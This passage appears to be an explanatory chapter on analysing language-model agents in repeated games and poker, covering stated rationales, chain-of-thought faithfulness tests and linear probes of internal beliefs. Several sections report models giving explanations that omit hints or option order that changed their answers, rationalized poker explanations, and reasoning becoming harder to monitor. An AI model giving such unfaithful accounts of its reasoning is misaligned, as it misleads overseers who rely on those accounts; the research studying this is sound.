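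Repeated searching also produces false shifts. An analyst who tests 200 unchanged agents at the 5% level should expect about ten significant results, even if each test correctly allows for its own search over rounds. Trying several measures, candidate lists or error rates adds more false results. Lorè and colleagues had 96 comparisons between play with and without messages, one for each combination of model, game and framing. If messages had made no difference anywhere, 96 independent tests at the 5% level would still have had a more than 99% chance of producing at least one significant result.

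They used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false results among those reported as significant. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\times 0.05$$

The tests with the $k$ smallest p-values then count as significant. With 96 tests, a p-value has to be below about 0.0005 if it is the only small one, but the threshold is higher when many tests have low p-values. After correction, messages made actions more persistent in 71 comparisons and less persistent in 5.

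The p-values come from resampling whole games instead of individual rounds. Rounds in one game aren't independent, because each move enters the history that both players react to. Treating 100 ten-round games as 1,000 separate observations would make chance differences look far more certain than they are. A search for strategy shifts has the same problem, because one early slip can change every later move in the game.

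## Collecting stated reasons and checking them against the action

When GRIM and WSLS fit the same moves equally well, we can ask the agent why it defected. An answer such as "they betrayed me in round seven, so I'm done cooperating" would favour GRIM, but only if it is related to how the model chose its move. A log lets us check whether the facts in a stated reason are right, whether the conclusion follows from them and whether the agent then acted on that conclusion. It's much harder to find out whether the reason omits something that influenced the move.

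### How to ask

A model writes its response one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. A stated reason can therefore influence the action only if the model writes it before the action. If an agent writes "call" and then explains why, the explanation can't have affected the choice, even if the game hasn't yet carried out the move.

A reason that the model writes before it acts may still not influence the action, because the model may already have settled on its answer, as in the studies that Tirapongprasert and colleagues cite.

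Researchers also have to choose whether the agent gives its reasons in free text or in labelled fields. In free text, the agent can mention something nobody thought to ask about, but someone then has to interpret it. A program can check labelled fields, but the agent will fill in every field it gets. If one of them is "opponent's likely strategy", the log will contain an estimate for every round, including rounds in which the agent would otherwise have ignored the opponent.

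The wording of the request for reasons also matters. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives several versions, and the default is "Make sure your reasoning supports your final answer choice." A model can follow this instruction by choosing first and then finding arguments for its choice. Another version instructs the model to include only its true reasoning and to leave out nothing that was causally important. This version is better, though the model may not be able to do what it asks.

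Asking the agent for its reason at every turn gives a complete series, but it uses more tokens and gives the question many chances to influence the agent. Asking every ten rounds uses fewer tokens, but if the agent changed strategy in between, its answer will be a reconstruction. A third option is to run the game without questions, copy the prompt from selected rounds, and ask for a reason and a move in a separate call whose output is kept out of the game. This leaves the play unchanged, but the reason given is for the move in the separate call, which may differ from the one in the game.

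Asking an agent for its reasoning can change how it plays. In Akata and colleagues' study, GPT-4 began to alternate with its opponent only when it had to predict the opponent's move first. In *GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2025), pairs of identical models played each other with different prompts. With a prompt that led it through the relevant questions, GPT-4o won 18 of 20 games of tic-tac-toe and 15 of 20 games of Connect Four against a GPT-4o that only gave its move. These results overstate the effect of asking for reasons, because the longer prompt also contained strategic advice. Even so, a request for reasons may change the play that a researcher wants to study, so it's worth running some games without the request and comparing the agent's moves in similar situations.

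### Checking the facts in a reason

GAMEBoT breaks each decision in its eight games into two or three questions with definite answers. In Surround, for example, each player steers a growing line and tries to make the other crash. The model must report what is in the four neighbouring cells, which moves are possible, and whether they lead to a safe path of at least ten empty cells. It writes each answer in a labelled bracket and then chooses a move. A program works out the correct answers and compares them with the model's.

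Of the 17 models tested, GPT-4o had the best average score on these questions, 0.52 out of 1. All the models are from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current systems. The cases where good answers led to bad results, or bad answers led to good results, are of more lasting interest.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.97 on the questions in Pong, but only 0.12 on results, on a scale from −1 to 1. Lin and colleagues went through the logs and videos and found that the model went wrong when it turned its answers into moves. It predicted the ball's position accurately, but then always tried to centre its paddle there, although the prompt had told it to use the paddle's corner. Because the game skips frames, exact centring was sometimes impossible, so the paddle swung back and forth and occasionally missed the ball.

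In poker, Llama 3.1 70B sometimes mistook two pair for a full house, a much stronger hand, then bet aggressively and lost all its chips. The bet made sense given the mistake, so the stated reason could well be faithful, though false. The model could also have been going to bet anyway and described its hand to match.

Models that answered the questions better generally won more games. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the answers explain the results. But a stronger model would probably do better at both even if its moves didn't depend on its written answers. Comparing one model's moves after right and wrong answers in similar positions would be a better test.

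### TriEx: an explanation, a profile of each opponent and an audit

*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) is a framework that collected three kinds of evidence about each decision in Texas Hold'em poker. Each player has two private cards and shares up to five others, which the dealer reveals in three stages called the flop, the turn and the river. Players bet before the flop and after each stage. They can fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise the bet. Six language models, including GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, played at tables with five rule-based players with fixed styles.

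The first view is the agent's own account, which it gives before the game carries out its action. The account consists of a short explanation and a structured record that contains the action, a few tags describing the decision, and pointers to the agent's evidence. The prompt includes an estimate of the agent's equity (its probability of winning the hand), so the agent doesn't have to work out its chances alone.

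The second view consists of opponent profiles, which the agent updates after each hand. It rates every opponent from 0 to 1 on five traits: risk tolerance, aggressiveness, bluffing, a tendency to call, and a tendency to stay in until the players show their cards. It also writes a summary and a reason for the latest changes. The code includes the profiles in the agent's later prompts. In the Werewolf study, by contrast, a separate program computed the belief snapshots.

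For the third view, a rule-based program and several language models audit the record. They label an explanation "rationalized" if it contradicts the action or the state of the game, gives an implausible justification, or omits relevant beliefs.

| Stage | Decisions | Rationalized, according to the program | Rationalized, according to the language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flop | 1,533 | 15% | 31% |
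| Flop | 411 | 27% | 61% |
| Turn | 291 | 33% | 64% |
| River | 192 | 39% | 65% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as the game gets more complex, but their labels mostly measure whether the explanation, the action and the facts agree. If an agent misjudges its hand, states that judgment as its reason and acts on it, the explanation is faithful, but the auditors could reasonably label it rationalized. The pattern in the table may therefore arise because agents misread difficult positions more often.

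The results for risky actions are also hard to interpret. The language models labelled 77% of the explanations for high-risk actions as rationalized, compared with 38% of the others. The program labelled all 278 high-risk cases that way, compared with 11% of the others. The 100% rate suggests that the program's criteria penalise risky actions directly. If so, its result isn't independent evidence about the explanations.

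When the auditors judged whether an agent had overestimated or underestimated an opponent's trait, they agreed with the opponent's recorded behaviour in 95% to almost 100% of cases, depending on the auditor. Their graded scores were much less reliable, with correlations between 0.12 and 0.72. It is therefore better to ask a model auditor whether an estimate is too high or too low before asking how far off it is.

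The profiles seem to reflect real behaviour, but the evidence is weaker than the high correlations make it appear. DeepSeek's aggressiveness ratings had a rank correlation of 0.9 with how often the five rule-based players raised. With only five players, random rankings would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 8% of the time. The published table also pairs the same trait with different statistics for different models. Gemini's aggressiveness ratings, for instance, are paired with how often the players folded. If the researchers chose the best match for each model, high correlations would be easy to find.

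The more convincing test changed the profiles. The researchers took one trait with value $p$ and replaced it by

$$p' = \sigma(\operatorname{logit}(p) \pm 2.5)$$

where $\sigma$ is the inverse of the logit function. This is a large change, which turns 0.5 into 0.92 or 0.08. They kept everything else in the prompt the same and ran each condition 50 times per model. Changing aggressiveness altered the action in 26% of cases, with 89% consistency with the expected direction. The figures for risk tolerance were 27% and 88%.

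So the agents do use the profiles in their prompts. We can't infer from this whether they would have formed the same beliefs without being asked to write them down, or whether the profiles match what researchers could decode from the model's internal states. The next section covers the second question.

### Do written rationales affect the moves?

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments between standard strategies and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The prompt gave the probability that the match would end after each round, which was 10%, 25% or 75% depending on the tournament. The models wrote a short rationale before each move, almost 32,000 in total.

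Two language models coded a random tenth of these rationales for whether each one mentioned how long the match might last and whether it included a hypothesis about the opponent. They agreed 84% of the time on match length and 87% on the opponent. Most of the disagreement about opponents seems to come from different definitions of a hypothesis. The Gemini coder looked for an explicit one, such as that the opponent plays tit-for-tat, while the Claude coder accepted any reasoning that depended on the opponent's past moves.

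Payne and Alloui-Cros then argue that the rationales are part of the decision rather than "spandrels", by-products that do nothing. They give three reasons. First, the model writes the rationale and the move in a single response, so the rationale constrains what comes next. Second, the rationales vary systematically with the moves. After an opponent's defection, OpenAI's models retaliated 76% of the time when their rationale discussed the opponent's strategy, and never when it didn't. Third, the rationales change in response to events in the game, which Payne and Alloui-Cros wouldn't expect from a machine that only produces justifications.

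These arguments don't rule out justification after the fact. A rationale written before the move can constrain it, but the model may already have been committed to that move. A model that was about to retaliate would probably also write about the opponent's behaviour, so rationales and moves would be correlated whether or not the rationale influenced the move.

The game situation can also affect both the stated reason and the action. When a match had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini's rationales rarely discussed the opponent. Payne and Alloui-Cros see this as strategic, because the opponent matters less when few rounds are likely to follow. But such short matches also consist mostly of first moves, when the opponent has not yet done anything to discuss. If a match ends with probability $q$ after each round, it lasts $1/q$ rounds on average, so first moves make up about $q$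 of all moves, or about 75% here.

| Chance of ending after each round | Expected share of first moves | Gemini rationales that didn't discuss the opponent's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 10% | 17 of 215 (8%) |
| 25% | 25% | 13 of 70 (19%) |
| 75% | 75% | 103 of 147 (70%) |

The last two columns are close enough that first moves could explain most of the difference. We could check this by looking only at later rounds.

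Their best evidence is a miscalculation Gemini made in the tournament where matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round. Gemini cooperated in only 2.2% of rounds in that tournament, and the coded sample contains just one rationale in which it mentioned the length of the match and still cooperated. In that rationale, it calculated that the match would last four rounds on average, but the correct figure is 1/0.75, or about 1.33.

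The mistake changes which move is best. Against a tit-for-tat opponent, steady cooperation earns 3 points a round, while steady defection earns 5 points once and then 1 per round:

| Expected length | Steady cooperation | Steady defection |
|---|---|---|
| 4 rounds (Gemini's figure) | 3 × 4 = 12 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| 1.33 rounds (correct) | 3 × 1.33 = 4 | 5 + 0.33 = 5.33 |

Gemini's unusual move therefore fits its unusual calculation, as we would expect if the calculation had led to the move. But this is a single case, and a model already inclined to cooperate might have made an error that favoured cooperation. It would help to know how often Gemini made the same mistake and defected anyway.

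Other rationales didn't support the move. In the same tournament, an OpenAI model correctly stated the 75% chance that the game would end, then chose to keep cooperating because this could build trust. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this almost a non-sequitur. The move matched the model's stated conclusion, but that conclusion didn't follow from the facts it gave.

### A poker study of where reasoning and action come apart

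*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, June 2026) measured separately whether an agent's conclusion followed from its reasoning and whether its action matched its conclusion. The agents played Texas Hold'em and ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner.

To check whether the agent's action matched its conclusion, Wang compared two ways of finding the conclusion. One program searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last match. The other read a line labelled DECISION, where the agent had to state its decision. Both programs then compared the conclusion with the action the agent sent to the game.

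| Model | Mismatch using phrases | Responses the phrase search could read | Mismatch using the label | Responses with a readable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Not meaningful | Under 1% | 1.4% | 62% |

With the phrase search, Haiku and Flash-Lite seem to contradict themselves in about a quarter of their decisions. Most of these apparent contradictions are parsing errors. If an agent writes "it's best to call here, though with a better hand I should raise", the program records a decision to raise. The phrase search had almost no text to work on in DeepSeek's answers because DeepSeek's reasoning is in a separate field.

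An analyst using the phrase search to look for strategy shifts could find dozens of rounds in which the agent supposedly abandoned its plan. The labelled decision is clearly the better record, but it comes just before the action in the same response, so a model can be consistent just by repeating its own word. The low mismatch rates are therefore very weak evidence that the reasoning led to the decision.

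To study the earlier step, Wang had agents write four labelled lines: EQUITY, POT_ODDS, RULE and DECISION. Pot odds are the minimum probability of winning at which a call pays off. If the pot contains $P$ chips and calling costs $c$, an agent that wins with probability $p$ gains $pP - (1-p)c$ on average, ignoring later bets. This is positive when

$$p > \frac{c}{P+c}$$

and the right-hand side is the pot odds. The prompt dictated the rule. The agent should fold if its equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call.

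In Wang's main example, Haiku estimated its equity at 42% and the pot odds at 16.7%, which are the odds when, for example, a player must call 10 chips to win a pot of 50. A call would then gain an average of 0.42 × 50 − 0.58 × 10 = 15.2 chips, so Haiku was right that calling was profitable. But under the rule it had just written down, it should have raised with any equity above 21.7%. Haiku called instead, explaining that its hand had only "marginal strength" against several opponents.

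The call isn't necessarily bad poker, because pot odds compare calling with folding, not with raising. Haiku also didn't choose the rule, since the prompt gave the exact wording for that line. Copying a rule and then departing from it is a failure to follow instructions, and it may not reveal much about how the agent would reason on its own. Haiku's explanation also appears after the decision line in the published example. If the response had the same order, the remark about marginal strength can't have caused the decision.

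Wang ran 150 hands with Haiku in this format and obtained 1,928 complete responses. A program estimated the true equity by simulating 500 outcomes for each decision, then used it to calculate a reference action. Haiku's action matched the reference 62.1% of the time. Wang sorted the mismatches with four readable lines into three kinds, and did the same for DeepSeek:

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
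|---|---|---|
| Mismatches sorted | 653 | 466 |
| Input error: stated equity off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Misapplied rule: plausible inputs, but the decision doesn't follow | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline: close to a threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |
| Misapplied rule, as a share of all complete responses | 11.3% | 3.1% |

DeepSeek rarely broke the rule. Its main problem was estimating equity, and about four fifths of its larger errors were underestimates. This comparison leaves out the 38% of DeepSeek's responses that lacked a readable labelled answer. Wang argues the missing answers are unlikely to account for such a large difference.

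Wang's analysis depends partly on whether the reference action is correct. Wang argues that it doesn't, because it compares the agent's own lines with each other, but Wang sorted only decisions that differed from the reference. A decision that broke the stated rule but matched the reference therefore wouldn't count as a misapplication.

In 217 of Haiku's 218 misapplications (99.5%), the rule called for a raise and the agent did something more cautious. Wang reasons that a model that was simply bad at comparing numbers would err in both directions. But raising is the most aggressive action available, so breaking a rule that calls for a raise always looks cautious. The rule also calls for raises often. When there's no bet to match, the pot odds are zero, so the agent should raise with any equity above 5%, even with a poor hand.

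To interpret the 99.5%, we would need to know how often Haiku broke the rule when it should have folded or called. The size of the departures is better evidence against careless arithmetic, because Haiku's stated equity was on average 0.19 above the threshold for raising.

In a further experiment, Wang told some agents to apply the rule mechanically. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6% to 68.8%, so Haiku could follow the rule more often than it had. Wang takes this as evidence that cautious language was overriding the rule. But the new instruction both forbade comments about the quality of the hand and ordered the agent to raise "even with a weak-looking hand". The order to raise might have produced the improvement by itself.

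Another of Wang's prompts gave the agents a rule without asking them to write out their reasoning. This didn't reliably improve agreement with the reference, which for Flash-Lite was 49.3%, compared with 55.9% for a prompt with neither a rule nor a request for reasoning. Wang suggests that, at least for Haiku, the difficulty is in applying the rule rather than knowing it. However, this prompt allowed agents to "call or raise" whenever their equity exceeded the pot odds, while the reference required a raise if the gap was more than 0.05. An agent that called with 42% equity in the earlier example would have followed its prompt but still been counted as wrong.

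Asking for reasoning may also have changed how the agents played, as Wang acknowledges for the labelled lines. Haiku's choices matched the reference in 53.1% of decisions when it gave only an action and 61.0% when it had to think step by step. For DeepSeek, which reasons before answering in either case, the figures were 54.7% and 54.4%. A researcher who adds reasoning prompts halfway through an experiment could therefore mistake their effect on Haiku for a change of strategy.

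### What a consistent reason can leave out

Even if all four lines agree, the agent may have chosen its action for a reason that appears in none of them. Wang's sample prompt lists the available actions in the order call, fold, raise. If this order made Haiku more likely to call, its estimates, rule and decision could still be consistent whenever calling was correct.

Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this kind of omission in 2023. According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), they changed irrelevant features of multiple-choice questions, such as the order of the options. The models often changed their answers, then gave logical-sounding explanations that didn't mention the feature. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues tested whether models needed their written reasoning. They compared answers with and without the reasoning, and also tried paraphrasing it or replacing it with meaningless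 tokens, according to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026). If the answer stays the same without the reasoning, the model probably didn't need it.

In more recent experiments, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a user's suggested answer. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint's influence. In tests by Chen and colleagues in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

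*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended these tests to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the share in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted this rate better than size did. Models acknowledged a user's suggestion 53.9% of the time, but hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time. This could be a problem in repeated games, where every prompt shows the agent its own earlier moves.

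A keyword search found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a log that stores only final answers could lose most of the evidence. The search may overcount, because a model can mention a hint without admitting to using it.

As in the poker study, the result depends on the method of measurement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. Models acknowledged the hint in 74.4% of cases according to a search for set phrases, 82.6% when language models also judged the cases, and 69.7% according to a stricter judge that required the hint to play a real part in the reasoning. For one model, the rates differed by as much as 30.6 percentage points. A difference in an agent's apparent faithfulness between two studies may therefore come from the use of different classifiers.

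*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews research finding that reasoning models tend to be more faithful than other models but are still far from perfect. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies showing that reasoning also tends to be more faithful when the task is hard enough that the model needs it to perform well. This is a reason to be cautious about the explanations models give in simple games. In Akata and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 chose between cooperation and defection in a single token, so a model may not need a paragraph of reasoning to make that choice. A long calculation of poker odds is more likely to affect the result.

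The text can also make a model's reasoning look worse than it was. *Opening the Black Box* describes "silent error corrections", where a model makes a mistake in its written reasoning and corrects it internally without updating the text. In a game log, this would look like a conclusion that doesn't follow from the written reasoning, although the model had used the right numbers.

*Position* (2026) describes a test that identifies the factors the chain of thought called decisive, changes them in the prompt, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. For example, if an agent says it defected only because its opponent never retaliates, we can add a retaliation to the history. If the agent still defects, its stated reason was at best incomplete. If it cooperates, the reason has passed only one test, and something the agent didn't mention may also have affected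 the choice.

Reading a model's reasoning may become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

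## Reading the model's internal states across a game

Researchers with a model's weights can look for its beliefs in the internal states it computes while choosing a move, without relying on what it writes. In the opening game, the model began to defect in round eight against an opponent that always cooperated. If its estimate of the opponent's strategy had changed from GRIM to ALLC just before that, a change of belief would be a more plausible explanation for the defection than a random slip, although a model can hold an estimate without acting on it.

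### Activations and linear probes

A language model passes text through a series of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, which later layers take as input. The model in the opening game has 48 layers, each of which produces 5,120 activations per token. The model turns the last layer's activations into a probability for each of the 152,064 tokens in its vocabulary.

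A single activation usually doesn't stand for anything as neat as "the opponent always cooperates", so a linear probe combines them all. For a yes-or-no question, it computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ holds one weight for each of them, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. The researcher runs many games against known opponents, stores the activations and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ matches the truth as well as possible. The probe then has to make predictions for new games. The model itself doesn't change.

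Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this kind of work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of information that activations contain. They warn that researchers still have to consider what they can legitimately conclude from finding that information.

A probe may calculate something that the model never did. Suppose an opponent has played A in 14 of 20 rounds. If the activations encode each move separately, a probe can add them up and output 70%. The model may also compute the estimate but not use it. A probe could perhaps read the round number perfectly from the activations in the opening game, but this wouldn't show that the model defected because it was round eight. To show that, a researcher would have to change the model's internal representation of the round number and see whether the move changes.

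### What probes found in three kinds of game

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used probes on three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B). The models had to answer immediately, usually with a single letter, so there was no written reasoning to study.

| Game | What the probes had to find |
|---|---|
| Repeated game with two actions, A and B, and random payoffs | The opponent's probability of playing each action; which of two described types it is; the Nash equilibrium |
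| Generalized Kuhn Poker, with three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting | An opponent's card |
| The Chameleon, where four players give one-word clues to a secret word that one of them doesn't know | Who that player is; the secret word |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the repeated games, the opponent played A with a fixed probability, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds.

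The researchers applied the probe to the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its move. They also used a verbal probe, which asked the model the same question in words. The internal probe was more accurate for four of the five targets in their main comparison. The exception was the secret word, for which they couldn't train an ordinary linear probe. Instead, they measured how closely the activations aligned with the model's own representation of each candidate word.

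This comparison somewhat favours the internal probe. For the repeated games, the probe was trained on about 2,600 games labelled with the right answers, while the model was not trained on the verbal question. Some of the gap may therefore come from what the probe learned about typical opponents.

To check whether the probe was doing the inference itself, Sobotka and colleagues trained a second linear predictor on the raw facts in the prompt, such as the payoffs and past moves. It did almost as well as the internal probe at estimating the opponent's probability of playing each action, which mostly requires counting. But it did no better than chance on the opponent's type and the Nash equilibrium.

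In one prompt, for example, a type 1 opponent plays A 28% of the time and a type 2 opponent plays it 63% of the time. A long run of As therefore points to type 2, but it would point to type 1 if the prompt swapped the two descriptions. A linear formula can't capture this, because the effect of each move depends on the descriptions. Since a linear probe can read the type from the activations, the model must have combined the moves with the descriptions. A stricter control would be to apply the same probe to an untrained network of the same size, in case any complicated mixing of the inputs makes the type easier to read.

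### How the estimates change during a game

If the agent starts with no preference between the two types in this example, a single A should raise its probability for type 2 from 50% to 69%. More generally, Bayes' rule says how far each move should shift an estimate. For an estimate $b_t$ of the opponent's type after round $t$, the change in the log-odds between types $z$ and $z'$ should be

$$\ln\frac{b_t(z)}{b_t(z')} - \ln\frac{b_{t-1}(z)}{b_{t-1}(z')} = \ln\frac{\pi_z(a_t)}{\pi_{z'}(a_t)}$$

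where $\pi_z(a_t)$ is the probability that type $z$ plays the observed action. In the example, every A should add about 0.81 to the log-odds in favour of type 2, in round fifteen as much as in round one.

Sobotka and colleagues correlated the actual changes with these expected changes. In the early rounds, the internal estimates followed Bayes' rule much better than the verbal ones, and Llama's updates were about the right size. Later, the internal estimates moved too little. The correlation fell below half its initial value by round ten of the repeated games, and in only three turns in poker and The Chameleon.

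If this is right, an agent that has played for a long time may be slow to notice that its opponent has changed strategy. The experiment doesn't test that directly, because the opponents in the repeated games never changed. The drift could also come partly from the probe. Late in a game, the right answer is often close to certain, and going from 98% to 99% raises the log-odds by 0.70, so a probe that is slightly too cautious near 0% or 100% would make the model seem to ignore new evidence.

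The models also retained some past moves in a more accessible form than others. The researchers trained a separate probe for each of the opponent's earlier moves, using Llama's activations from round fifteen. The probes for the first and most recent moves learned quickly, in about 20 passes through the training data, while those for moves in the middle of the game took longest. People likewise tend to remember the beginning and end of a list best. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at first, defecting in the middle and cooperating again near the end. To test this prediction from the probes, they would need to play such an opponent against Llama and see whether the model reacts less to defections in the middle.

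### Does the model act on its estimate?

If an opponent plays action $a'$ with estimated probability $b(a')$, the best response is the action $a$ with the highest expected payoff:

$$\arg\max_a \sum_{a'} b(a')\,u(a,a')$$

The researchers computed the best response to the estimates they had decoded in 1,000 repeated games. In about 95% of games, this response would have earned more than the model's own play. For Llama, it would have achieved 96.2% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent. Llama's own play closed only 34.4% of the gap between random and optimal play.

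The 95% figure overstates the problem because it compares the best response with the model's full set of action probabilities. A model that gave the best action a probability of 99% would still count as falling short. The 34.4% figure is more informative because it reflects the size of the loss.

A low payoff also needn't mean that the model failed to use its estimate. When all payoffs are random and independent, in half of all games one action is better whatever the opponent does. The sample prompt is one such game, since B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points and A earns 4.2 or 4.4. A model that plays A there has failed to compare the payoffs, and a better estimate of the opponent wouldn't help. The prompt also states that players may adapt their strategies, but the benchmark assumes an opponent that never adapts, so it would count any attempt to influence the opponent's later moves as a mistake.

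This test decodes the opponent's probability of playing each action, which the simple predictor could estimate almost as well from the list of past moves. So the result shows that the model had enough information to play better, but not that it had worked out a belief and then ignored it. Sobotka and colleagues found the same shortfall when they used the estimates the models stated in words, which is stronger evidence that the models fail to act on what they can work out.

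The researchers used steering to test whether the decoded estimate affects the move. They added a multiple of the probe's weights $w$ to the activations to shift the estimate in a chosen direction without changing the prompt. If the estimate affects the move, the model should play as it does against an opponent for whom the new estimate is true. In the repeated games, steering brought the model's play closer to this expected play in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The result was close to chance for gpt-oss in poker and at chance for the secret word in The Chameleon.

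This weak effect may mean that the model hardly uses its information about the opponent, or that it uses another internal representation that the probe's direction only partly captures. Sobotka and colleagues argue that either would be a failure to turn available information into good play. The difference matters when explaining a particular move, however, because a decoded estimate can't be the reason for the move if the model didn't use it.

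Other results suggest that action labels influenced Llama's choices independently of its beliefs. When A was the best response, Llama often gave it a probability above 90%, but when B was best, B's probability was lower and much more variable. Llama still favored the letter A when the prompt listed B first. An agent like this could seem to change strategy just because a new prompt template renamed the actions. Swapping the labels in some games would reveal the problem.

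The models could also play well when their estimate of the opponent was hard to find. In the hardest version of the type-guessing task, they had to work out each type's strategy from its payoffs, and probe accuracy fell to near chance in some cases. Yet Llama chose the best response to the true type 94% of the time. It may have reacted directly to the past moves and the payoffs, without first deciding which type it faced. A model's play may therefore change without any change of belief for an analyst to find.

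A simple correlation between beliefs and moves can hide the effect of beliefs. Across games, the correlation between Llama's estimate of the probability that the opponent would play A and its own probability of playing A stayed below 0.15. But when the payoffs change from game to game, the same estimate favours A in some games and B in others, so even a perfect player would show a correlation near zero.

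### Asking the model after every sentence

Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied the same 14-billion-parameter model as in the opening game, with the same ten-round window. The model reasons at length before it moves. They ran 250 thirty-round games, 50 against each of five opponents: ALLC, ALLD, TFT, GRIM and RANDOM, which cooperates half the time.

They split the model's reasoning into sentences. After each sentence, they copied the text up to that point, ended the reasoning there and asked two multiple-choice questions: which of the five strategies the opponent was using, and whether the model would cooperate or defect. They asked these questions only in the copies, so the questions couldn't affect the game. They then read the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters. The "belief" in this study therefore comes from a verbal probe, whereas Sobotka and colleagues mainly used internal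 probes.

In round fourteen of one game against ALLC, the model spent its first ten sentences going over the prompt and leaned towards cooperation. In sentence 11, it noted that the opponent had cooperated in almost all rounds, and its probability for ALLC rose above chance. It then wavered, starting several sentences with "Wait", as it reread the history and corrected its impression that there had been exceptions. Its belief in ALLC stabilised around sentence 34, when it wrote "So regardless of my choice, the opponent has always Cooperated." About five sentences later, the probability of defection rose sharply and stayed high until the end.

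This explanation is much more detailed than a list of moves could provide, but it can't account for round eight of the opening game, because the model had only cooperated until then. The phrase "regardless of my choice" makes sense only if the model had defected at least once in the recent history. The argument can explain why a model keeps defecting, but not why it first defects.

The table below shows the answers before and after the model wrote its reasoning, averaged over all rounds. The probabilities of defection come from the published probabilities of the best move. They aren't available in this form for GRIM, because the best move depends on whether the model has already defected.

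| Opponent | Correctly identified, before → after reasoning | Probability of defecting, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| ALLD | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| RANDOM | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| TFT | 49% → 51% | 29% → 65% |
| GRIM | 10% → 21% | Not available |

Without reasoning, the model's chance of defecting was about 30% against each of the four opponents for which we have a figure. Reasoning made it much more likely to defect against all four. Defecting is the best move against ALLC, ALLD and RANDOM, so reasoning seems to improve the model's play against them. Against TFT the best move is to cooperate, and reasoning cut the model's chance of cooperating from 71% to 35%, although it identified the opponent about as often as it did without reasoning.

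So much of the improvement could come from a general drift towards defection. The model's beliefs still seem to make some difference. It defected less against TFT than against the others, and it tended to cooperate in TFT rounds where it ended up identifying its opponent correctly.

### Right answers that the model gave up

In 94.6% of the TFT rounds where the model ended with the wrong opponent, it had the right answer at some earlier point in its reasoning. In round ten of one game, the probability of TFT was close to 1 from about sentence 50 to sentence 67. The model then came to one of its own earlier defections in the history and reasoned away from the correct answer over the next few sentences. By sentence 75 the probability of TFT was close to zero, and the probability of defection began to rise.

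Tirapongprasert and colleagues see this as a sign that the model commits too early to a wrong belief and rarely recovers. The example supports them, but the 94.6% figure alone is weaker evidence than it looks. The model named TFT about half the time before it had written any sentences, and its answers often changed. Random guessing among five strategies after each of 20 sentences would produce the right one at least once in about 99% of cases. A useful comparison would be how often the model named a particular wrong answer during rounds that it ended with the right one.

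The answer scored as wrong may have been reasonable. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the prompt no longer shows how the defection began. The visible history then fits TFT, ALLD and GRIM equally well, so the model cannot tell which it faces. Tirapongprasert and colleagues recognise that several opponents can look the same in a ten-round window, but they still score the answers against the true opponent. Some of the errors therefore come from the window rather than from the model's reasoning.

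### Does the belief come before the decision?

To find out which changes first, the researchers looked at how belief and action moved from sentence to sentence. Let $\Delta b_k$ be the change in the belief probability after sentence $k$, and $\Delta a_k$ the change in the action probability. With a lag of one sentence, the regression has the form

$$\Delta a_k = \beta_{ba}\,\Delta b_{k-1} + \gamma\,\Delta a_{k-1} + \text{error}$$

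$$\Delta b_k = \beta_{ab}\,\Delta a_{k-1} + \delta\,\Delta b_{k-1} + \text{error}$$

The coefficient $\beta_{ba}$ measures how well a change of belief predicts the next change of action, after accounting for the previous change of action, and $\beta_{ab}$ measures the reverse. Both are standardised, so they express changes in standard deviations. $\beta_{ba}$ was larger than $\beta_{ab}$ at every lag and for every opponent.

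| Opponent | $\beta_{ba} - \beta_{ab}$ | Median point in the reasoning where the belief settled |
|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0.126 | 29% |
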